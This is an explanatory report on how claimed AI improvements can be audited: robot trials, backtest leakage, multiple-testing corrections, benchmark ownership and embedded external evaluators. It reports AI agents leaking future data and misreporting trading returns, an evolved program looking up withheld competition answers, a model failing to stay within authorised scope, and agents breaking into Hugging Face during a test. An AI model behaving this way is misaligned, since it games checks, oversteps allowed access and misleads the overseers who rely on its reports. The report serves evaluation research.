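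Entrants cannot get the answer by memorising published structures, because it is not yet public. They also cannot practise on the test cases, because the organisers give no scores before the deadline. In the 2020 contest, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 achieved a median score of about 92 out of 100 on the main measure of accuracy. Believing this result did not require trusting DeepMind to choose the proteins or score its own predictions.

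| | US laboratory emissions test | CASP |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the conditions? | The regulator | The organisers, using proteins that laboratories offer |
| What can entrants know in advance? | The full driving schedule | The type of task and the sequence, but not the structure |
| Can they rehearse on the actual test? | Yes, as often as they like | No |
| Can they treat the test as a special case? | Yes, with software that detects it | Only by putting extra work into the contest proteins |
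| Does the verdict control use? | Yes, a car needs a certificate | No |

Extra human effort is the one form of special treatment still possible. A human team might spend weeks on a contest protein that an ordinary user would submit to a program. Separate deadlines for automatic systems and human teams help with this, because the automatic entries give a better idea of what that user would get.

CASP uses proteins that laboratories happened to be studying, not a random sample of all proteins, and the measured structures can contain errors. Like any published test, it also needs new cases for each contest.

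### What a small number of trials can establish

Robot trials take staff time and wear out equipment, so many studies run only a few. If a robot succeeds in 16 of 20 trials, or 80%, the 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with this count, runs from about 56% to 94%. If the true rate were at the lower end, the chance of 16 or more successes would be only 2.5%. If it were at the upper end, the chance of 16 or fewer would be 2.5%. The interval narrows to 71% to 87% with 80 successes in 100 trials, and to 76% to 83% with 400 in 500.

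Even after 20 successes in 20 trials, the true success rate could be as low as 83%. RL-100, a robot-learning system in the survey by Luo and colleagues, succeeded in all 1,000 of its evaluation episodes, which would put the lower limit at 99.6% if the episodes were independent.

Comparing two versions is harder still, because both results are uncertain. In one experiment in the survey, a robot rewarded for partial progress practiced handling crumpled garments and improved from 4 successes in 12 attempts to 8 in 12. If practice had no effect, a change at least this favorable would occur about 11% of the time. A matched robot rewarded only for complete success ended at 2 in 12. The difference between the robots' final results is stronger evidence, because a difference at least this favorable to the partial-progress reward would occur only about 2% of the time if the two methods were equally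 good. However, this is one of the systems whose final scorer the survey could not identify.

Evaluators need about 80 trials of each version of a system to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in success rate from 60% to 80% at the 5% significance level. In the GPT-6 Astra evaluation, one manipulation trial on a real humanoid robot took more than an hour. At an hour per trial, 160 trials would take almost a week of continuous operation. Detecting a rise from 80% to 85% would take about 1,800 trials in total.

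These figures assume independent trials, but repeating the same scene adds less information than an independent trial would. Most of Wang's 486 failures came from the same four starting scenes, and the fridge results for each scene were identical from round 90 to round 102. The robot clearly could not do the task in those scenes, but the failures are much weaker evidence about other kitchens.

Developers can reduce the number of physical trials by screening candidates in simulation and testing only the best on hardware. AnyRank gives more trials to controllers that are hard to tell apart, and Luo and colleagues report that it needs up to 50% fewer trials than earlier rigorous methods. RoboArena divides the work among seven institutions, whose evaluators compare pairs of controllers without knowing which is which. Large effects also take few measurements to detect, which is why tests of three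 cars were enough to raise concerns about Volkswagen.

### When a measurement counts as an audit

A physical measurement can serve as an audit of a claimed improvement only if the system and its update loop do not control how the measurement is set up. Before the first trial, someone outside that loop defines success, chooses the sensor, decides when to judge the result, fixes the number of trials, and draws test conditions from the range in which the system will work. These conditions should include disturbances the system has not practiced on. The developers then freeze the two versions being compared.

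During the trials, the two versions run in random order under comparable conditions, and the system is not updated on anything it observes. Every trial started is recorded in a log that the system cannot edit. If a learned detector scores the trials, people who do not know which version they are watching also score a random sample from each version, and evaluators use their scores to correct the detector's results. Evaluators also check whether the system behaves differently when the usual signs of a test are absent, as the researchers did by driving the cars on ordinary roads.

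The report gives the count, the interval, and the number of different scenes, machines and training runs the trials covered. If the interval for the difference between versions includes zero, the audit has not confirmed an improvement, even if the candidate's success rate was higher.

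## Historical test sets as an audit

In a *backtest*, developers ask a system to do something like forecast last year's elections or trade in last year's market. The outcomes are already known, so developers can score the system within minutes, whereas physical trials are slow. The term "historical test set" also covers a *regression suite*, an archive of old test cases for checking that a system can still do what it used to do.

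Backtests use past outcomes, which nobody can change, but this does not make them independent. The outcomes are already known, so the system may have been exposed to them before the test. Developers can also choose which period of history to test on and rerun the test as often as they like.

### Outcomes in the training data

In July 2020, newspapers reported that Kodak had obtained a loan to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs. On the next trading day, its shares rose by as much as 318%. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) uses this case to show how a backtest can go wrong. A language model that is given the headline and "predicts" a rise may be recalling the actual rise, because its training data probably included both the announcement and coverage of the surge. This is *look-ahead leakage*, the use of information from after the date of the forecast. Unlike ordinary benchmark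 contamination, it can occur even if the test question isn't in the training data, because later news can reveal the outcome.

The usual check treats a higher score on events before a model's training cutoff than on events after it as a sign of leakage. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check is unreliable. They tested five leading models only on questions settled after their cutoffs, so none could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions. A model's training data is legitimately more informative about the months just after its cutoff than about later ones, and this produces the same pattern as leakage. They also prove that forecasts and outcomes alone cannot distinguish leakage from this legitimate advantage, however many questions the test contains.

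Even a partial memory of what happened can make a model's forecasts look much more accurate. Forecasters often use the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), where lower is better. Suppose a model with no memory of an event would give it a 20% chance, and the event happened. Its score would be 0.8², or 0.64. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 60%, the score falls by three quarters, to 0.16.

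Zhang and Stadie planted leaked answers in training data and confirmed that leakage has this kind of effect. They trained two copies of a model on the same text, except that one copy's documents stated the outcomes of past forecasting questions. The inflation in that copy's score was close to zero for questions with no planted documents and rose steadily to 0.063 Brier points for questions with 64. To measure leakage in models whose training data is unknown, they compared each model with a similar one that could not have seen the outcomes, or looked for a sudden change in accuracy at a known training cutoff. They found a sign of leakage in GPT-5.5 at its cutoff, but no significant sign in five other models that would have looked suspect under the usual check.

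The simplest remedy is to use only events that happened after training ended. Stated training cutoffs can be wrong by months, so *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) suggests the model's release date as a safer limit. Another remedy is to train a separate model for each period on text from before it. *DatedGPT* (2026) does this for stock prediction. One of its models had a Sharpe ratio (a measure of return relative to risk) of 3.20 without look-ahead and 3.65 with it. This method can give a clean result for the models trained this way, but not for a larger commercial model trained on recent text.

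### Later knowledge in old records

Forecasting systems often search the web, and developers try to recreate the past by limiting the search to pages from before a certain date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested such filters on about 390 settled questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. At least one page revealed the answer for 41% of the questions with Google's filter and 55% with DuckDuckGo's.

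One question, dated November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filtered search returned a 2016 article whose text did not reveal the answer, but its list of related stories mentioned a launch in December 2023. On 93 questions for which the search had revealed the answer, a model's average Brier score was 0.24 with clean pages and 0.11 with pages containing major leaks. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so nearly all the apparent skill came from the leaks. El Lahib and colleagues used the same model to detect leaks and to make forecasts, but its leak ratings agreed fairly well with those of human annotators.

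Search results can still reveal later information after pages containing it are removed, because today's search engine ranks old pages using today's knowledge. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and got results about US politics, an association that became strong only after the attack on the Capitol in 2021.

Official figures change too. Enron restated several years of earnings, and many databases no longer hold the original numbers. A trading system tested on the restated figures would avoid Enron's shares because of information no investor had at the time. *Point-in-time data* solves both problems. It consists of copies of pages and figures saved on the date in question, searched with a method that does not depend on later events.

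Agents that build their own backtests often break these rules. In *FinCosmos*, Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026) had four coding agents find market data on the web and test a trading strategy under a fixed data cutoff. The agents delivered the requested strategy in 25 of 120 sessions. Ten of those 25 sessions used data from after the cutoff, and in one more the trades depended on later information. The agent's trades did not reproduce the returns it reported in any of the remaining 14.

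### Which questions and periods survive

Someone has to choose which part of the past a historical test set covers. A developer who tests a trading system only on years when the market rose will overestimate it, just as a developer who picks easy tasks will overestimate a coding system.

Including only settled questions can also give away answers. Paleka and colleagues imagine a question from 2021 asking whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100. A "yes" could not have come before 2026, so a forecaster who knows that a test made in 2025 contains only settled questions can infer that the answer is "no" without knowing anything about her health. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set, and at least 10% in another, had settled early in a way that made forecasting unnecessary.

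Questions written afterwards are also skewed because news reports mostly cover things that happened. Suppose a company closes in early 2025. A forecaster in 2024 could reasonably have been asked about its revenue later that year, but someone writing questions from 2025 news will probably leave the company out. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could correctly answer over 80% of the yes-or-no questions in one such set by exploiting shortcuts in the questions.

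The remedy is to use questions written before the outcomes were known, and only those that would be settled by the test date whatever the answer. For stocks, the equivalent is to draw companies from the list as it stood on each past date, including those that later failed.

### Outcomes of decisions nobody made

A record of past decisions shows the outcomes of the choices people made, but not of the alternatives. Suppose a bank approved 700 of 1,000 loan applicants, and 665 of them (95%) repaid. A new system would also approve 700, including 600 of the same people, of whom 582 repaid. The other 100 people it would approve never received a loan, so nobody knows whether they would have repaid. The new system's repayment rate could be anywhere from 83% to 97%, and no analysis of the repayment record alone can establish whether it is better than the old one.

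The bank can fix this only in advance, by approving a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject. If it approves one in twenty, each of these loans can count as twenty applicants when it later estimates how another rule would have performed.

Trading has a milder version of the problem. Prices exist whether or not a system trades, but a large purchase would have raised the price. In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gençay (2026) adds estimated fees and price effects to each simulated trade. This is reasonable, but the estimates come from a model rather than the historical record. Forecasts that nobody acts on don't have this problem.

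### The best of a hundred worthless strategies

A backtest with perfect data can still mislead if developers run it on many strategies. If they test 100 worthless ones on the same history, the best will look about 2.5 standard errors better than it is, as in the null loop described earlier.

In finance, the usual score for a trading strategy is its *Sharpe ratio*, which is the average return above that of a risk-free asset, divided by the standard deviation of those returns and scaled to one year. With y years of data, a worthless strategy's Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1/√y. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculate that with five years of data, a researcher who tries 45 independent worthless strategies can expect the best to have a Sharpe ratio of 1, which looks respectable. They also point out that holding back part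 of the history does not prevent this by itself, because the researcher can try again after each failure.

The *deflated Sharpe ratio*, introduced by Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, corrects for the number of attempts. It first estimates the score that the best of N worthless strategies would reach by luck:

S₀ = √V × [(1 − γ)Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γΦ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))].

V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across all the strategies tried, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, γ is about 0.577 and e about 2.718. The part in square brackets is 1.57 for 10 strategies and 2.53 for 100. The second step measures how confidently the winner's ratio S beats this threshold over T periods:

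DSR = Φ[(S − S₀)√(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃S + (γ₄ − 1)S²/4)].

Here S and S₀ are ratios per period, such as per day. The terms γ₃ and γ₄, the skewness and kurtosis of the returns, adjust for lopsided returns and rare large losses.

Suppose a strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years of normally distributed daily returns. If the researcher tested nothing else, the confidence that it beats zero is over 99.9%. If it was the best of 100 independent attempts whose scores varied as much as chance predicts, the threshold rises from zero to 1.13. The confidence that the strategy beats this threshold, the deflated figure, is 0.79, below the usual cutoff of 0.95. The strategy would need a ratio of about 1.87 to pass. In a real case, *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026) reports a deflated figure of 0.423 for the best of 901 trading policies. A figure under 0.5 means that the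 best policy scored lower than the best of 901 worthless policies would be expected to score by chance.

The correction depends on counting every attempt. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) counts all 545 trials in its log, which gives a threshold of 0.26 per day, or about 4 per year, for one strategy tested over 139 days. All of the paper's strategies fell far below that threshold.

The attempts may also not be independent. Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, found that 100 strategies proposed by a language model behaved like 6 to 8 independent ones. By chance, the best of seven independent worthless strategies would look about 1.4 standard errors better than it is, compared with 2.5 for the best of 100, so counting all 100 as independent can set the threshold too high.

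A search with access to its threshold can lower it by adding mediocre strategies. Suppose it has tried 50 strategies and adds 50 more that all score exactly the average. Doubling the count would by itself raise the threshold by 11%, but the spread of scores shrinks by 30%, so the threshold falls by 22%. Gençay proposes either a minimum value for the spread or a rule that the threshold may never fall.

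With the correction built into the search, 36 of 37 runs reported finding nothing they could certify, while all 16 runs without it reported a strategy. On later data that the searches had not used, no group's selected strategies had a return clearly different from zero. The correction therefore changed what the searches reported but not the quality of what they found.

Deflation does not protect against leakage. In the earlier of the two studies, Gençay deliberately included a strategy that used future prices. It had a Sharpe ratio of 35 and passed every statistical test, because its results were far too good to be luck.

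### Looking up the withheld answers

Past competitions are another kind of historical record, and their answers may be available outside the official answer file. MLE-bench turns old Kaggle competitions into tasks for AI agents and awards medals by comparing the agents' scores with those of the original human entrants. *Evolutionary Ensemble Search* (Madrigal-Cianci and Chordia, 2026) describes a system that evolves programs for such tasks and reached a medal score on 19 of 22.

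Their published record flags four of the 19 for using external sources or historical lookup. In a task to predict which requests for free pizza succeeded, the program looked up the answers in an outside source and got a perfect score. Of the other three, one used an outside image source, one used a library of old books to identify authors, and one used a method the record labels as historical lookup or exploit discovery. The three runs listed as confirming the pizza result all submitted the same file.

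Nobody had altered the grader in any of these tasks. Madrigal-Cianci and Chordia point out that this does not show that the rules were followed, because a grader checks the predictions and not where they came from. They also warn that a result without a flag may not be clean. Leaving out the four flagged tasks would give 15 medals in 18 tasks, but that figure would still need an audit of each program's sources. The developers had also seen their grades between runs, so they describe the total as a development result and not as an independent agent's success rate.

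Blocking internet access during the test stops the system from looking up answers online, but it can still use answers it has already stored. Auditors therefore need a log of every source the system used, including its saved notes.

### Archived test suites

An archived suite tests only whether the new version can still do what the old one could. This matters because updates often fix one thing and break another. In the replay experiment by Tayebati and colleagues described earlier, more than half of the rejected rules had fixed their target failure but broken a case that used to work.

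A suite of this kind cannot show new gains. If the current version passes every case, a candidate's score can only stay the same or fall. A candidate that has learned to fix a new class of bugs will get the same result as one that has learned nothing. Chen, Zhu and Zheng require any claim that gains accumulate to be supported by an audited score on a fixed set of tasks after each retained update. That set would have to include some tasks that the system cannot yet do.

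An archive of solved tasks can also make an agent appear to have lost ability when it has not. Suppose the coding agent has a 90% chance of solving each of the 200 easy tasks and a 30% chance of solving each of the 200 hard ones. In one run it solves about 180 easy tasks and 60 hard ones, and the developers archive those 240. If the same agent tries them again, it will solve about 162 easy tasks and 18 hard ones, which is 180 of the 240, or 75%. Its score on the archived tasks falls from 100% to 75%, although the agent has not changed, because the archive included tasks it had solved by luck. Developers can avoid this error by running the old version again alongside the new one.

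Once the agent or its developers can see which archived tests fail, they will repair those failures first, and a perfect score then shows only that these particular cases still work. A failure is still informative, because a system that fails a test used in its development has probably regressed. Developers can use an open suite for everyday checks and keep a second, hidden sample of old cases for the audit. They also need a rule for retiring cases, or the suite will count changes that users want as failures.

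### Tests on events that have not happened yet

In a *prospective test*, evaluators collect predictions first and then wait for the outcomes. Bailey and colleagues describe an early example in which the researchers Leinweber and Sisk presented an investment strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results six months later. ForecastBench and FutureX now test language models in a similar way, by collecting forecasts on questions that have not yet been resolved. CASP, the protein structure prediction contest, also collects predictions first, but the structures already exist and only the measurements are new.

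| | Past events | Archived suite | Future events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the answer reach the system first? | Yes, through training data, search or revised records | Yes, once the system or its developers have seen the cases | No, if the forecast is locked in time |
| How long does a verdict take? | Minutes to hours | Minutes to hours | Weeks to years |
| Can developers retry after a bad result? | Yes, on the same events | Yes, on the same cases | Only on new events |
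| What could explain a good score? | Skill, luck or leakage | Old abilities intact, or practice on the suite | Skill or luck |

Luck can still affect prospective tests. If 100 forecasters with no skill enter, one will still come first. Forecasters can also gamble, as in Paleka and colleagues' example of someone who picks a winner for an evenly balanced election and bases every other political forecast on that guess. This strategy does badly half the time, but it is more likely to top a ranking than forecasting with honest uncertainty. A model may also copy probabilities that people have published, and so appear as good as they are without any skill of its own.

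The main drawback of live testing is the time it takes. A strategy with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5 would need about 25 years of live results for an 80% chance of passing an ordinary 5% test. A self-improving system may replace its model every few weeks, so the results for one version can arrive long after it was last used. Tests with many short-term questions are faster, but they measure short-term forecasting.

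For these reasons, developers will continue to use backtests. A bad result can be valuable because a forecaster that does poorly despite possible leaks is unlikely to do better without them. A good result needs more support, since leaks may have inflated it.

### When history counts as an audit

A record of past events can audit a claimed improvement under these conditions:

- The events happened after the release of every model in the system, or the evaluators have measured the leakage against a clean reference and subtracted it.
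- The system sees only data saved at the time, and a log outside its control lists every source it used.
- Someone outside the update loop fixed the questions and the period without knowing the outcomes, and the set includes failures as well as survivors.
- The record contains outcomes for the decisions the new system would make, or the old decisions included enough random variation to estimate them.
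- The developers froze the system before its first run on this history, or the analysis corrects for every earlier attempt, including abandoned ones.

Few backtests of language models meet all five conditions. The first becomes harder to meet with each new release, because the period of history after the model's training starts again from zero. A backtest that doesn't meet them all can still guide development and rule out weak candidates, but a claim of improvement then needs a prospective test.

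An archived test suite can audit the narrower claim that an update has not damaged old abilities. For that, someone outside the development loop must choose the cases and keep them hidden, and the old and new versions must run on them under the same conditions. Even then, the result applies only to the kinds of work in the archive.

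## Evaluations external to the model but controlled by its developer

A company can isolate a test from its AI system and still control the result that everyone else sees. Even if the engineers behind the coding agent hide the 400 tasks from it, the engineers can test ten versions and report only the best score. For a customer or a regulator, the company is the party being evaluated, so it matters who selects the test cases, how many versions the company may submit and what happens after a bad result.

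### Who owns the questions

Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard unpublished mathematics problems, in November 2024. The next month OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of them, while no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of them with their solutions. Epoch's contract had prevented it from saying so earlier, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known. OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train on the problems.

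Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders had no way to check. Epoch therefore published the terms and set aside about 50 problems, giving OpenAI the questions but not the solutions. For Tier 4, a harder set that Epoch added in 2025, it withholds the solutions to 20 problems. A model that had learned from the answers OpenAI holds should do worse on the problems with withheld solutions. When Epoch tested GPT-5.2 Pro on 48 Tier 4 problems, the model solved 10 of the 20 with withheld solutions and 5 of the other 28, which gave no sign of an unfair advantage. The result doesn't rule out a milder advantage, since a company that has the questions can still practise on similar problems.

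An evaluator that brings its own tasks takes the choice of tasks away from the company. METR writes many of the tasks it uses to measure how long a job an AI agent can complete. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, builds its own tests of dangerous abilities such as hacking. OpenAI describes its work with outside laboratories as open-ended testing in which each team uses its own methods. Goldfarb and colleagues go further by keeping their test prompts secret from the companies. They aim to keep about 65% of the prompts the same so that results can be compared over time, and to replace the rest as the subject changes.

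The company still decides which version of the model such evaluators get and when. Until recently, they often received only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is too late. Some of the worst failures may happen while a company is using a model internally. Many risks depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested.

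METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes one way to start evaluating earlier. The participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' unedited written reasoning, and non-public information about how staff used and monitored them. METR plans to repeat the exercise at intervals instead of waiting for a product launch. But the companies approved which non-public information could appear in the report, so they kept some control over what readers learned.

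In another kind of review, the developer selects the evidence. METR (2026) examined an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. A reviewer in this position can find weaknesses in the company's argument, but may not notice that the company never collected some relevant evidence.

Independent results matter more because developers' own figures are hard to reproduce. Reuel and colleagues compared cases where a developer and an outsider reported on the same model and test. The developers supplied none of the basic settings needed to repeat the run, and the outsiders supplied 16.6% of them. Where several organisations reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Different settings could explain much of this, but readers cannot tell when the settings are unpublished.

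### How many versions a company may submit

On Chatbot Arena, a user puts a question to two unnamed models and picks the better answer, and the site converts these votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that the site had let a few companies test many unreleased versions privately and publish only the results they wanted. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and chance affected each rating independently, the highest rating would be about two standard errors too high on average.

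Private testing also gives a company data. The researchers estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's test data, while 83 models with publicly available weights had received about 30% combined. To measure how much this data helps, they trained a model on varying amounts of it. The model won 23.5% of comparisons on a related test called Arena-Hard when trained on none of the site's data, and 49.9% when that data made up 70% of the training mix.

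LMArena, which ran the site, objected that the experiment did not measure performance in the real votes, because Arena-Hard uses a fixed list of prompts and a language model as judge. It also said that a company which submits fewer versions than its rivals is not treated unfairly. The researchers wanted a public limit on private versions and a ban on withdrawing scores. LMArena replied that publishing scores for unreleased models made no sense because nobody else could test them, but it was willing to change how it chose which models users saw.

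LMArena's objection to the experiment is fair, but the number of private versions still matters. Fresh votes after release would remove the part of the winner's score that came from luck, but not an advantage gained by tuning many versions to the tastes of the site's voters. That advantage is real on the site but may help little elsewhere.

A simpler problem had emerged with Llama 4 a few weeks before the paper appeared, when the model Meta submitted for ranking differed from the one it released. The submitted model, an experimental version tuned for conversation, reached second place on LMArena. The public version later ranked 32nd. LMArena said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and revised its own rules to require fair, reproducible evaluations. More votes for the experimental version could not have corrected the error, because the public could not download that version.

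ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests AI systems on visual puzzles, divides its puzzles into three sets to limit their exposure. Anyone can practise on the public set. The private set is used only in contests where entries run without internet access. Commercial models run on their developers' servers, where the developer could in principle see every puzzle sent, so ARC Prize tests these models on a third set, which it calls semi-private. ARC Prize runs the test itself but has to rely on the developer not to keep the puzzles.

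In its 2024 technical report, ARC Prize acknowledged a real risk of overfitting even to the private set, because four contests had used the same 100 puzzles and produced more than 10,000 scores. It wrote new puzzles for the second version of the benchmark.

ARC Prize's results for o3 also show why an evaluator has to identify the version it tested. In December 2024, a preview of o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private puzzles, and 87.5% with far more computing power. The version OpenAI released four months later, which the company confirmed was a different model, scored 53% at its medium setting. In Epoch's own test on FrontierMath, the released model scored about 10%, compared with the 25% OpenAI had announced, although the two tests also used different problems and amounts of computing. The earlier scores were not necessarily false, but they were for a system that customers could not buy.

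### What happens after a bad result

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal report, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The evaluation stopped a release even though it was external only to the model. OpenAI chose the tests, ran them, judged the results and made the decision.

Such a decision should be taken seriously even though the company made it alone, because companies have reasons to act on their own bad results, including lawsuits, lost customers and staff concerns. But outsiders see only the cancellations that become public, so they do not know how many other models went on sale despite similar results.

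The EU's AI Act gives part of this decision to the European Commission. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can require access to a model, including its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU, and it can fine a developer that refuses. A developer could not lawfully reverse the Commission's decision, whereas OpenAI could reverse its own decision on GPT-6.1 Astra at any time.

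The Commission's power applies mainly to models that reach the market. Apollo Research is worried about the period before then, when a company can train a model and use it internally for months. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A recall power would have come too late to prevent that. Courts can act before a product is released, but they usually act after the harm. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, alleging that the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

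### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside investigators may also get little time, as happened after the Hugging Face incident. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit examined it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had two days at OpenAI at first, and six in total after being invited back twice. There was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. An investigation that relies on such agents can repeat their errors, for the reasons given in the section on graders.

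In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same pledge. The evaluators would work inside the company and examine its training and safety practices as well as its finished models.

Anthropic gave METR such access in October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions. METR may criticise these publicly without revealing the redacted material.

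Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic has three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of a risk report, is at that level. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

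Anthropic's decision to pay the consulting firm Accenture to act as an evaluator fits poorly with that standard. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that firms doing this work should have no other significant business with the developer. The risk is that Accenture could lose more than its evaluation fee if it writes a harsh report.

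In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, has published the terms of its agreement in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, reviewing the tests the company uses to detect deception and similar behavior. They will see a handful of models, including at least one for internal use only, and many records from training and testing.

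OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team and decides on any request for more access. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It cannot publish results about internal-only models, even if those are its most serious findings. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report and can delay a release, so those findings could still lead to a binding decision, but only within OpenAI's own organisation.

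Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models might covertly work against their developers. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

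METR is to study OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Choosing the largest run is sensible because it is a fixed rule that leaves OpenAI little room to offer its best-behaved run. METR would set its own priorities within that run, but it could not look for worse problems in smaller runs. OpenAI acknowledged that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed.

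Goodfire's work is closer to development. Its researchers will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's staff find and correct faults. This may make the models safer, but feedback that OpenAI uses to change a model is part of the model's development, even when an outside company supplies it. Someone else would need to audit the resulting model.

Advance notice can cause the same problem less visibly. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix findings before assessors publish them. This is normal practice for security holes, because early publication would help attackers. But if the finding is a score, a developer could use the delay to tune the model until it passes the same test. The evaluator should then report the original result and use new cases to check the repair.

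### Who holds which power

The table compares two of these arrangements with the Commission's powers and with the voluntary White House accord, which six large technology companies signed in September 2026.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | White House accord | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each person | Each company | The Commission |
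| Who pays? | METR, under Anthropic's plan for nonprofits | Transluce, with OpenAI paying for computing | Not settled | The public |
| What access is given? | Close to that of Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, tests and records | Not settled | Whatever the Commission lawfully requires |
| Who may publish? | METR, after redactions | Transluce, after redactions and only on released models | Not settled | The Commission, within confidentiality rules |
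| Who may stop a release? | Anthropic | OpenAI or its board committee | The company | The Commission, in the EU |

The accord encourages each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". As CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* notes, the accord leaves open how to fund evaluators, what they may see and to whom they report. A company could satisfy it with either a thorough audit or a cursory one. The accord has still had some effect, since OpenAI cited it when announcing its four agreements.

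Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which provides for annual independent audits from 2028. A legal duty is harder to abandon than a pledge, and a fixed yearly schedule prevents a company from asking for an audit only when it expects a good result. The audits' value will depend on who appoints and pays the auditor, which records the auditor can demand, and whether a bad report affects a release.

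On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, METR and Transluce both fall short of the top mark for control because the company invited them and can refuse their requests. The Commission could get the top mark for control. All three probably have to work from records that the developer keeps, which would get a low mark for evidence unless the developer cannot alter them. The lowest mark decides the grade, so legal power would not raise the grade without trustworthy records.

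### What each side of the dispute gets right

Developers have good reasons to do most of their testing themselves. Their engineers know how they trained a model, can test every intermediate version and can stop a bad training run within hours. An outside team that stays for six weeks may still be getting familiar with the system when a new version replaces it. Security is also a concern. Anthropic argues that some safety-relevant information would help malicious actors or competitors, so it prefers to show that information to a few evaluators and let them publish their conclusions.

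Critics reply that a party with money at stake in a release cannot certify it. Goldfarb and colleagues compare such certification to a company auditing its own accounts or a drug maker approving its own drugs. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) extends the objection to evaluators that a company invites in. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority it grants. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks cannot dismiss those supervisors.

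Most criticism of OpenAI's program concerns access. Mowshowitz welcomes the program and calls the four organisations good choices, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. Transluce says its own terms do not give it access comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

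The rule about conversations matters because employees often know which problems the official tests miss. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it described as breaches of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC, two of them said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Either way, other employees may now be more cautious about what they tell an evaluator.

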